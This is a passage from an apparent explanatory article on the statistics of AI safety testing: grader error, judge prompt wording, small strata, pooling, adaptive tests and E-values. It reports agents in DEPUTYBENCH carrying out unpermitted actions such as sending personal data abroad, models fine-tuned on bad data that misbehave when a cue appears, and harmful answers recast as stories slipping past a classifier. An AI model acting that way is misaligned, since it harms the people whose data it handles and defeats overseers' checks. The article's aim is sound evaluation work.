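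The correction also fails when a grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader that detected only about a fifth of the known defect patterns in AI agents that handle transactions. The grader flagged no responses in one part of the data, and the paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a grader is uninformative, which is a little too strong. If the grader's sensitivity were 0.2 in that part, finding no flags among 300 responses would make a true rate above about 5% unlikely. But a grader that flags nothing in one context may have a sensitivity close to zero there, and testers need human labels to find out.

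### Twelve sets of instructions for one grader

A grader's error rates depend on its instructions as well as on the responses it grades. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* measured the effect of instructions by having one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same responses under 12 prompts. The responses came from six models that each answered the 400 requests in the HarmBench benchmark once.

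Half of the grading prompts asked for a claim-by-claim analysis and half for a single overall judgment. Half gave the grader an expert persona and half didn't. Each of the four combinations had three wordings, all with the same definition of harm.

| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Largest change from rewording alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20 |
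| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 14 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 11 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2 |

DeepSeek's rate varied by 24.2 points overall, and by up to 20.1 points between prompts that differed only in wording. For instance, the rate was 20.3% when the grader's instructions began "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness" and 37.5% when they began "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content".

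A stricter prompt raised some models' rates more than others', so comparing models under the same prompt doesn't cancel the prompt's effect. DeepSeek's rate was 10 points above GPT-4.1's under the prompt most lenient toward DeepSeek and 32 points above it under the strictest.

The ranking changed much less than the rates. Under all 12 prompts, DeepSeek was the least safe model and MiniMax the safest. Only two of the 15 pairs of models swapped places, and both included Sonnet, which was grading its own responses. The study reports that Sonnet and GLM-5 swapped in 83.6% of resampled datasets, but it counts a swap whenever the order differs between at least two prompts. In the actual results, Sonnet had the lower rate under nine prompts and GLM-5 under two, with one tie.

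Harmful rates for copyright requests, a quarter of the benchmark, varied by 39.6 points across the grading prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and harassment didn't vary at all. Whether a paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful is open to dispute, so the prompt's wording probably matters more for copyright. A comparison between copyright and cybercrime could therefore depend heavily on the grading prompt.

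The study has no human labels, so it can't show which prompt is the most accurate. In a second experiment with three graders, GLM-5 gave higher harmful rates than the other two. However, GLM-5 graded only with the third wording of each prompt, which was also the strictest wording when Sonnet graded. The design therefore can't separate the effect of the grader from that of the wording.

### Apologies and stories

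Response style can sway a grader even when the content stays the same. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as graders on 2,303 pairs of responses to safety-related prompts. In one test, the grader compared a response with a copy that began with an apology and a refusal but then gave the same answer, so the right verdict was a tie. Nine of the 11 graders favored the apologetic copy, whose wins exceeded its losses by 39 to 97 percentage points. Command R favored the original by 49 points.

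The effect was smaller when the graders compared responses from two different models. Adding the apology to all of one model's responses changed its win rate by at most 15 points. Making responses longer without adding information changed it by 2 points or less. Swapping the order of the two responses changed it by up to 29 points. The graders are models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

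These tests had graders pick the safer response, so they don't show how much an apology would change the measured rate of harmful responses. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested graders that label one response at a time. They had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as stories. New human labels matched the original ones. Yet the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to detect harmful responses, missed 6 of the 50 harmful responses in their original form and 18 in story form. Its false alarms fell from 11 to 7.

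Its observed harmful rate would therefore be 55% for the original responses and 39% for the stories, although the true rate is 50% in both. A role-playing app could look safer than an ordinary chatbot for this reason alone. The sample is small and the paper gives no error bars, but the extra misses are unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the 18 missed stories included none of the 6 responses missed in their original form, McNemar's test would give p ≈ 0.02. The effect also depends on the grader, since Llama Guard 3 missed no more harmful responses as stories than in their original form.

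### Why overall agreement can mislead

Developers often defend a grader by reporting its overall rate of agreement with people, which can hide low agreement in a small stratum. A grader that agrees with people on 96% of 900 chat responses and 60% of 100 medical responses still has an overall rate of 92.4%.

The same pattern appears in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's data, where Llama 3 70B agreed with human annotators on 71% of pairs overall, but on 78% of those about child sexual abuse material and only 59% of those about self-harm. Half of the pairs were about child sexual abuse material, and fewer than 5% were about self-harm. In Contreras's study of 20 models, the human rater disagreed with about 16 of 226 labels. The grader could have made one or two mistakes in each of the ten domains, or failed badly in one of them.

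Agreement can also be high because harm is rare. If 5% of responses in a stratum are harmful, a grader that labels everything safe agrees with people 95% of the time and has a sensitivity of zero. Testers should therefore report sensitivity and specificity for each stratum, with the number of human labels used to estimate them.

Easy cases can also raise a grader's agreement with human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses to harmful requests, many of which used jailbreaks. On a balanced subset, four safety graders did little better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier correctly graded 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

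However, people labeled only responses that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade, so the graders would do better on a typical set of responses. The result is a reason not to treat overall agreement as evidence that a grader is accurate on disputed cases. The design also can't show how many harmful responses the flagging grader missed.

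### What better grading costs

The most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of responses in each stratum. Suppose experts label 200 chat responses and 200 medical responses from the opening example, and the grader labels so many more that its sampling error is negligible. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error around the true rate of 10%.

| Method | Chat (points) | Medical (points) |
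|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 | ±4.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±2.6 | ±7.4 |
| PPI++ | ±2.2 | ±3.6 |

For medical responses, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than the 200 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than human labels alone.

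PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the grader to refine them:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (grader's rate on all responses − grader's rate in sample)

PPI++ chooses λ to minimize the estimate's variance. When the grader is poor, λ is near zero and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. The estimate can still be inaccurate. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 14 points instead of 4.8.

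Ten strata with 200 labels each would take 2,000 expert judgments, and a new model might need a fresh set. When harm is rare, a random sample also contains few harmful responses. The 200 medical responses would include about 20 harmful ones, enough to place the grader's sensitivity roughly between 0.5 and 0.9. Testers can send the experts more of the responses the grader flagged, but they also need to include some unflagged ones to find misses, and then weight each label by the inverse of its response's chance of being selected.

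Using several graders costs less than using experts, but it helps only if the graders make different mistakes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose a panel of three graders whose biases partly offset one another. The panel was less sensitive to apologies than most single graders. However, it agreed with people on 70% of pairs overall and 59% of pairs about self-harm, which was no better than Llama 3 70B alone. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which four graders agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. Agreement between graders, such as the 89.9% in Kadadekar's quantization study, is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with people.

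Where possible, graders should also not know which condition a response came from. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant hid the models' names from their human annotators and randomized the order of the responses. Testers can do the same for an automated grader and remove the wrapper before grading. This takes little effort, but sometimes the grader needs the context, because drug dosing instructions may be appropriate in a hospital tool and dangerous in a chat with a teenager.

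Blind grading can't hide a response's style. Testers can check whether style affects the grader's errors by taking responses that people have already labeled, adding apologies or rewriting them as stories, and measuring the errors again. Responses with added apologies don't need new human labels, but people should check a sample of the stories to make sure that rewriting hasn't removed the harm.

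## What small strata can and cannot show

Two hundred expert labels per stratum may be affordable for ten strata, but four factors, such as subject, wrapper, language and scaffold, make 625 combinations if each has five levels. The 520 requests in AdvBench are too few to put one in each combination, and a test with 10,000 responses would average only 16 per combination.

### How many clean trials a stratum needs

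A stratum in which testers saw no harmful answers can still have a harmful rate well above zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that all n trials are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1%,

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 4.95%.

A model with a harmful output rate of 1% or more has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a harmful output, so 299 clean trials support a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. For n clean trials, the upper limit at the same confidence is roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three.

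| Claim | Clean trials per stratum | Total for 12 strata |
|---|---|---|
| The overall rate is below 1% | About 25 | 299 |
| Each stratum's rate is below 1%, taken one at a time | 299 | 3,588 |
| All 12 rates are below 1% | 546 | 6,552 |

The first row gives little information about any single stratum, because 25 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 11%. The last row uses the Bonferroni correction, which limits the total chance of error to 5% by allowing each of the 12 claims a twelfth of that 5%. Even without the correction, testing all 625 combinations would take 186,875 trials.

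A rule that allows no failures can also fail good models. A model with a harmful rate of 0.2% has a 55% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, but less than a 0.1% chance of doing so in all 12 strata. Testers can plan for 473 trials per stratum and allow one failure, which supports the same claim and gives this model a 76% chance of passing in a given stratum. They have to choose this rule in advance, because adding trials after a failure would raise the chance of passing a dangerous model.

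### Rare harms

Some harms are so rare or so serious that a limit of 1% isn't much use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result can show about them. The calculation compares a dangerous harmful rate, p, with an acceptable rate half as large. After n clean trials, the odds that the model is the dangerous one are multiplied by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

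Suppose a model gives harmful answers at either a dangerous rate of 1% or half that rate. A run of 138 trials with no harmful answers halves the odds that the model has the dangerous rate, and a run of 458 cuts those odds to a tenth of their starting value. If both rates are ten times lower, the same reduction requires about ten times as many trials. The table shows how often a model would produce no harmful answers at all.

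| True harmful rate | 520 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 36.8% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 trials. At that limit, a clean result can't halve the odds if the dangerous rate is below about 1 in 72,000. The limit depends on the budget. A million automated trials would move the boundary to about 1 in 720,000, but a tester who needs human graders or long agent tasks will run out of money much sooner.

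A better search can help more than a larger benchmark. Suppose a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. It would take about 4,400 clean trials with random prompts to lower the odds as much for a dangerous rate of 0.1%. Real testers would have to measure these success rates by running the same attack on models already known to be dangerous or acceptable. Kaur also warns that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, learning from each one, has run only one trial.

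Kaur claims that for common harms, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure, but this is easy to misread. With 520 prompts, a dangerous model with a 1% rate of harmful answers would give about five on average, and an acceptable model with a 0.5% rate would give about 2.6. A single harmful answer is therefore also evidence for the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges later in the paper. It still proves that the model can produce such an answer, a possibility that no number of clean trials can rule out.

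### Repeated runs of the same task

The calculations so far assume independent trials. Suppose testers reach 300 clean trials by running 30 tasks ten times each. If each task either always or never leads to harm, the nine extra runs per task add no information, and the testers have only 30 independent trials. The upper limit on the harmful rate is then 9.5% instead of 1%.

Most cases fall somewhere between these extremes. A common approximation is

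effective number of trials = total trials / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 trials count as about 158, for a limit of about 1.9%. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own harmful rate, is more accurate and puts the limit at about 1.4%. Neither calculation can get ρ from a clean test, because every result is the same. Testers have to estimate it from other data or assume the worst.

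An agent's repeated attempts at the same task can be highly correlated. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) used HiBayES, a statistical framework from UK AISI, to analyze 11,650 attempts by four models at GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants. On most tasks, the models succeeded in all their attempts or in none. A beta-binomial model, which allows each task its own success rate, predicted the results better than a model that didn't.

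Reports don't always make clear what counts as a trial. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and the card reports harmful results for four prompts. The rate per prompt is about 1.2%, but readers can't calculate the rate per response because the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses out of the 1,640 sampled.

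Whether repeated runs help depends on which kind of accuracy the testers want to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the particular questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the similar questions the test might have included.

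In a stratum with 20 tasks and a harmful rate of 10%, the variance of a single response is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Suppose 0.04 of this comes from differences between tasks and 0.05 from variation between runs of the same task. The table shows the resulting standard error of the harmful rate.

| Target | Each task run once | Each task run 50 times |
|---|---|---|
| These 20 tasks | 5.0 points | 0.7 points |
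| All similar tasks | 6.7 points | 4.5 points |

With more runs, testers can measure the rate on these 20 tasks as precisely as they like. But the standard error of the estimated rate on similar tasks can't fall below about 4.5 points until they write new tasks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Testers can make a small stratum look better tested than it is if they report one narrow interval without saying whether it applies to only these tasks or to similar ones too.

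### Four tasks with most of the failures

Zhao and Lin (2026) give an example of failures concentrated in a few tasks. In *DEPUTYBENCH*, they tested whether agents working for simulated companies would carry out actions that the requester wasn't allowed to order, such as sending personal data abroad. In one experiment, six models each worked on 27 tasks three times. The models should have held back every time, because the company's records either showed that the action wasn't permitted or lacked the information needed to tell.

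| Task | Records deny permission | Deciding records missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-border total | 2 of 18 | 26 of 36 |
| Policy-revision count | 2 of 18 | 14 of 36 |
| Safety-record batches | 0 of 18 | 11 of 36 |
| Consent withdrawal | 1 of 18 | 10 of 36 |
| Other 23 tasks | 12 of 414 | 39 of 828 |
| All 27 tasks | 17 of 486 (3.5%) | 100 of 972 (10.3%) |

The models went ahead 6.8 percentage points more often when the deciding records were missing. Treating all 1,458 runs as independent would give a 95% interval of about 4.3 to 9.3 points for this gap. Zhao and Lin instead drew 27 tasks at random from the original 27, allowing repeats and keeping all of each task's runs together. They did this 10,000 times, recalculating the gap each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from 1.9 to 13.0 points, an interval more than twice as wide. Some draws included the cross-border task several times,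 while about a third left it out.

Removing the four tasks at the top of the table shrinks the gap to 1.8 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 4.3. Zhao and Lin chose these tasks after seeing that they had the most failures, so removing them was bound to shrink the gap. The analysis still shows where the failures occurred. Three of the four tasks required a complete running total, such as the number of records already sent abroad, but part of that total was missing.

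On those three tasks, the models went ahead in 51 of 108 runs. All six did so at least once on the cross-border task, so one faulty model can't explain the result. But a claim that agents mishandle incomplete totals in general would rest on only three tasks, however many times the models ran them.

### Chance findings among many strata

Testing many strata produces false alarms, just as testing many configurations does. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 5% of the time in each of 50 strata, and testers run 20 prompts in each. The chance of four or more harmful answers in a given stratum is 1.6%, but the chance of this happening in at least one of the 50 is 55%.

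A tester who named medication dosing in advance and then found four harmful answers out of 20 would have fairly good evidence of a problem there. The same four answers would be much weaker evidence if the tester had picked out medication dosing as the worst after looking through all 50 strata. This is the main reason to name strata in advance, and Kaur recommends that developers publish their harm categories and decision criteria before testing. Zhao and Lin label the breakdown by task as exploratory for the same reason. For their planned tests on six models, they used the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with a sixth of the usual threshold, the next smallest with a fifth, and so on.

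Corrections for multiple comparisons are cautious when they make it harder to claim that all strata are safe, but not when they make it harder to raise an alarm. With 50 strata, a Bonferroni correction would require six harmful answers out of 20, rather than four, before testers could call a stratum's rate significantly above 5%. A stratum with a true rate of 20% would reach six only about 20% of the time, compared with 59% for four.

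Retesting on new prompts avoids this trade-off, as it does for configurations. If testers run 100 new prompts and look for at least ten harmful answers, a stratum with a rate of 20% will almost always reach ten, and one with a rate of 5% will do so about 3% of the time. Naming strata in advance shouldn't stop anyone from retesting a surprising result.

### Partial pooling

Another response to noisy strata is to use the other strata to improve each estimate. Partial pooling pulls each stratum's rate towards the average, and pulls harder when the stratum has little data:

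estimate = (harmful answers + k × average rate) / (trials + k)

The calculation gives each stratum k imaginary trials at the average rate. Analysts usually estimate k from how much the strata differ. If the average rate is 2% and the true rates typically lie within 1.4 percentage points of it, k is about 100. A stratum with no harmful answers in 20 trials then gets an estimate of 2 / 120 = 1.7%, which is more believable than zero. A stratum with 400 harmful answers in 2,000 trials gets 19.1%, close to its observed 20%.

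Partial pooling usually reduces the average error across all strata. In the example above of 50 equally safe strata, it would have pulled the apparently dangerous stratum back towards 5%.

But suppose one stratum really is dangerous. The average rate is 2%, this stratum's true rate is 20%, and testers have run only 20 prompts in it. If they see the expected four harmful answers, the estimate is

(4 + 100 × 0.02) / (20 + 100) = 5%.

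A safety team that investigates any stratum with an estimate above 10% would almost never investigate this one. The estimate would exceed 10% only if at least 11 of the 20 answers were harmful, which would happen less than once in a thousand tests. If the team used the raw rate instead, it would investigate 79% of the time. The formula used for the estimate also gives an untested stratum exactly the average rate.

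The method goes wrong here because it assumes that analysts have no reason, before seeing the results, to expect one stratum to differ more than another. That assumption may be reasonable for 50 kinds of office work, but probably not for a set that includes both recipes and pathogens.

#### Ways to protect a dangerous stratum

Analysts can weaken the pull by assuming either that strata vary more, which makes k smaller, or that most strata are alike but a few could have any rate. The table compares these options for a stratum with 20 trials. The last column assumes that 95% of strata follow the k = 100 pattern and 5% could have any rate.

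| Harmful answers | Raw rate | k = 100 | k = 10 | Mostly alike, a few outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 20% | 5.0% | 14.0% | 14.3% |

Both alternatives would lead the safety team to investigate the stratum with four harmful answers. But a single harmful answer, which could easily be bad luck, changes the estimate much less when analysts allow for outliers. The 5% share of outliers is a guess, so analysts should check whether other plausible values change the conclusion.

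Analysts can use a feature of a stratum, called a group-level predictor, to choose which average to pull its rate towards. If other high-risk subjects average 15%, the rate for a biology stratum should move towards 15% rather than 2%. With k = 100, its estimate would then be 15.8%. This works only if the test includes enough high-risk subjects to estimate their average. Analysts also need to choose the groups without looking at the results.

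Developers should also publish the raw counts. From "4 of 20", readers can calculate a 95% interval of about 6% to 44%, which shows that the stratum needs more testing. They can't calculate that interval from an estimate of 5% alone.

#### The priors in HiBayES

Luettgau and colleagues recommend partial pooling for AI evaluations and say it gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. Their main examples have far more data. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated accuracies of 47% and 84%. Their method puts the model's overall accuracy midway between the two, while pooling all the questions gives about 78%. Luettgau and colleagues consider the midpoint the sensible answer, but it depends on giving coding and reasoning equal weight.

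That example also uses a tight prior, an assumption made before seeing the data, that domains differ by roughly 0.1 in log odds. Around an average harmful rate of 2%, a spread of 0.1 would put about two thirds of strata between 1.8% and 2.2%. A stratum with a 20% rate would be 25 times that distance from the average in log odds. If the spread stayed at 0.1, four harmful answers out of 20 would raise the estimate only to about 2.1%. The method can increase the spread to fit the data, and thousands of answers were enough to separate coding from reasoning, but 20 answers from one unusual stratum might be too few.

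Luettgau and colleagues argue that priors are defensible because analysts state them openly and others can criticize them. They also recommend simulating results from the prior before using it. A safety team that did this would find that the simulations almost never produced strata with a rate of 20%, and could choose a wider prior. The paper doesn't test the method on a small stratum that is actually dangerous.

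Two of its other recommendations are risky for small strata. The first is that analysts don't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because a single model estimates everything together. Pulling extreme results towards the average reduces false alarms, but how well this works depends on the prior. The second is to treat two rates as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely within the wider one. By that rule, a stratum with no harmful answers in 20 trials could count as equivalent to a large stratum with a rate of 2%, even though the small stratum's rate could be as high as 13%. Strata with less data have wider intervals, so they pass more easily. A margin fixed in advance, like the 2 points that Gringras used for scaffolds, avoids this problem.

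Keller and colleagues also use partial pooling, through mixed models that give each question its own difficulty. They tested 22 models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. NIST reports that mixed models often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, with similar estimates, but rely on more assumptions. These results are for whole benchmarks, so they don't show whether the method is safe to use on a small stratum.

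### Where to spend the next test

Testers can get more from a limited budget by putting more tests where the results vary most. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for this in 1934. To estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible, the number of tests in each stratum should be proportional to

share of use × √[rate × (1 − rate)].

The table divides 1,000 tests between three strata.

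| Stratum | Share of use | Harmful rate | Tests in proportion to use | Tests by Neyman's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 89% | 2% | 890 | 730 |
| Cyber | 10% | 30% | 100 | 268 |
| Biology | 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 2 |

Neyman's rule lowers the standard error of the overall rate by about 13%. But it gives biology only two tests, because biology contributes almost nothing to the uncertainty in the overall rate. Testers also have to estimate the rate in each stratum before they can allocate the tests. If 20 pilot tests in biology turn up no harmful answers, the estimated rate is zero, and the rule assigns biology no further tests. Testers who care about each stratum should first give every named high-risk stratum enough tests to support the claim made about it, such as 299, and use Neyman's rule only for the remaining tests.

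#### Choosing individual prompts

Item response theory applies a similar idea to single prompts. It estimates a model's ability, θ, and two properties of each prompt: its difficulty, b, and its discrimination, a, which measures how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. The chance of a safe answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

and the prompt's information about the model's ability is a² × P × (1 − P). A prompt that a model has a 50% chance of answering safely is about 25 times as informative as an equally discriminating one with a 99% chance. An adaptive test chooses the most informative prompt, updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer, and then chooses again.

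*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. About ten adaptively chosen prompts estimated a model's full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than ten random prompts, while using 97–99% fewer prompts than the whole benchmark. The advantage fades as tests get longer, and with 50 prompts, random choice did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

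In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found similar savings on only some benchmarks. On HarmBench, random prompts ranked models about as well as adaptive ones. On SafetyBench, about 556 random prompts gave a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full results, while the adaptive method hadn't reached that level after 3,000.

The most impressive result from these short tests also shows why they can't replace a stratified one. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories, six adaptively chosen prompts gave a rank correlation of 0.91. Six prompts can cover at most six of those categories. The method relies on the assumption that a model's general ability predicts its answers in the rest, so a model with one unusual weakness could score well without being given any prompt that would expose it.

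The assumption of one general ability also fits safety poorly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found at least two distinct abilities and probably three: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling harm that depends on context. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. A separate 25-prompt test for truthfulness ranked models on TruthfulQA with a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for 25 prompts spread over all eight benchmarks.

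Separate short tests for each stratum would help, but each needs enough prompts and enough previously tested models to estimate difficulty and discrimination. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that these values depend on which models were tested. A prompt that every earlier model answered safely appears uninformative, yet a new model might fail it. Both studies discard prompts on which all models gave the same result, including any that every model failed. Those prompts don't help to rank models, but they matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to deploy one.

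Unusual patterns of answers can reveal some local differences. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be as cautious as possible only on the type of harm they normally handled worst. A statistic based on failures on easy prompts and successes on hard ones flagged 90% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. The same statistic might reveal a weakness confined to one stratum, but the researchers didn't test that, and they used 196 prompts, not ten.

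Adaptive tests also can't supply the 299 clean trials needed for a bound, because those trials must be a random sample from the stratum and adaptive tests use deliberately unusual prompts. Developers could run a short adaptive test on each new version to look for changes, and keep a separate random sample for every stratum in which they want to claim a low harmful rate.

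## Contexts that nobody tested or recorded

Testers can sample every stratum they have named, but not a context nobody has thought of. An unrecorded factor may confound a comparison between models, or it may mark a context missing from the test where a model that looked safe fails. Analysts can put limits on the first problem by calculating how strong the factor would have to be to explain the observed difference. They can't do this for the second problem because they have no results from that context.

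### How strong a missing confounder would have to be

Suppose that, after adjustment for subject, model B gives harmful answers to 6% of requests in a usage log and model A to 3%. The log doesn't record users' intentions, so B's risk ratio of 2 might arise only because malicious users prefer B. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strongly such an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both the choice of model and harmful answers to produce the whole ratio.

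The statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this reasoning about smoking in 1959. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and some skeptics suspected that some trait caused both smoking and cancer. Cornfield and colleagues showed that if smoking had no effect, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Their argument assumed a single yes-or-no confounder whose effect was the same for both groups.

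Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, removed these restrictions. Let M be the number of times more common the factor is among B's requests than among A's, and H the number of times more likely a harmful answer is when the factor is present. (For a factor with several levels, M and H are the largest such ratios.) The factor can inflate the risk ratio by at most

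bounding factor = (M × H) / (M + H − 1).

If malicious requests are twice as common for B and three times as likely to draw a harmful answer, the bounding factor is 6 / 4 = 1.5. The true risk ratio is then at least 2 / 1.5 = 1.33, so B would still be the more dangerous model. The table shows how much confounding would be needed to explain away the whole ratio of 2.

| M | Smallest H that could explain a ratio of 2 |
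|---|---|
| 2 or less | No value is enough |
| 2.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 2.25 |

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed reporting the point where M and H are equal, which they call the E-value. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)),

so a ratio of 2 gives 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41. Analysts invert a ratio below 1 before using the formula. VanderWeele and Ding also recommend an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest 1. If the interval for B's ratio ran from 1.3 to 3.1, that E-value would be only 1.9.

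An E-value measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away an association, which a p-value does not measure. In one example, breastfeeding was associated with a 20% lower risk of childhood leukemia (p < 0.001), and in another with half the odds of ovarian cancer in the mother (p = 0.006). There is stronger evidence against chance for the leukemia result, but a weaker confounder could explain it away, because its E-value is 1.8, compared with 3.4 for ovarian cancer.

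### What the E-value leaves out

The formula does not account for how common the factor is. With M and H both at 3.41, the factor explains a ratio of 2 only if all of B's requests are malicious and 29% of A's are. If the shares were 34% and 10%, M would still be about 3.41, but the factor would produce a ratio of only 1.47. The E-value also covers only confounding, so it does not account for a grader that raises more false alarms on B's answers, which could produce the ratio of 2 by itself.

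Whether an E-value is reassuring depends on where the data came from. In the earlier example of a log that didn't record difficulty, the larger model looked 1.87 times as dangerous as the smaller one, which gives an E-value of 3.1. But advanced requests were four times as common for the larger model and five times as likely to draw a harmful answer. The bounding factor was therefore 2.5, large enough for a true ratio of 0.8 to appear as 1.87. Routers sort requests by difficulty on purpose, so an E-value of 3 from a router's log is not very reassuring.

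Critics complain that the E-value is only the risk ratio in another form. *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* (Sjölander and Greenland, 2022) discusses objections from both directions. Ioannidis and colleagues argued that dozens of modest confounders could together exceed even a high E-value. Greenland argued that a low E-value may be too alarming, because adjusting for strong factors such as age and sex can also remove much of the bias from related unmeasured factors.

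Sjölander and Greenland ran a simulation based on records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients, comparing the risk of a later psychiatric diagnosis in those who had used certain painkillers and those who hadn't. They treated 14 recorded factors as the only confounders, which made the true risk ratio 1.15. Without adjustment for these factors, the ratio was 1.24 and the E-value was 1.79. The combined factors had an M of about 10 and an H of 261, far above the E-value, yet they changed the ratio by only 7%. When many factors are combined, M and H compare the most extreme combinations, so they can be huge even if the bias is small. A confounder that exceeds the E-value could therefore explain a result away, but won't necessarily do so.

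Researchers also tend to find their own E-values reassuring. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found 87 papers with 516 E-values, and only 14 of the papers concluded that confounding threatened their main results. In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) replied that authors should name the confounders they suspect and compare the E-value with the associations of measured factors. They accept that if three or four important confounders are known but unmeasured, researchers probably can't answer the question with the data. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) replaces the E-value's threshold with a probability.

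AI testers can often avoid this debate by measuring the missing factor. If they suspect that factor is difficulty, they can label a few hundred logged requests by hand and estimate M and H directly, or rerun those requests through both models.

### Failures outside the test set

Sensitivity analysis starts from an observed difference, so it can't help when a test shows no failures because it left out the context where they occur. Suppose 0.1% of a model's traffic comes from a context in which it gives harmful answers half the time. A prompt drawn at random from the traffic has a 0.05% chance of revealing the problem, and the chance that 1,000 such prompts all miss it is

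(1 − 0.001 × 0.5)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

Testers would need about 6,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If they knew which context to test, five prompts from it would give them a 97% chance. A service with ten million requests a day would give about 5,000 harmful answers a day in that context.

These figures assume that the prompts represent real traffic. A test set of any size will miss a failure if it never includes the context in which the failure occurs. The upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate after n clean trials applies only to the kinds of requests that the testers sampled.

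### Cues from the training data

Experiments on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, have produced contexts that nobody tested or recorded. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also misbehaved on unrelated subjects, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three ways to prevent it: mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, fine-tuning on harmless examples afterwards, and rewriting the training prompts so that the bad behavior seems acceptable.

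The standard test consists of eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Dubiński and colleagues asked them with and without a cue from the training data. In the first row of the table, the cue is a change of subject, such as asking how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry".

| Fine-tuning | Model | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | Fish or the sea | 0% | 1.4–8.7% (three questions) |
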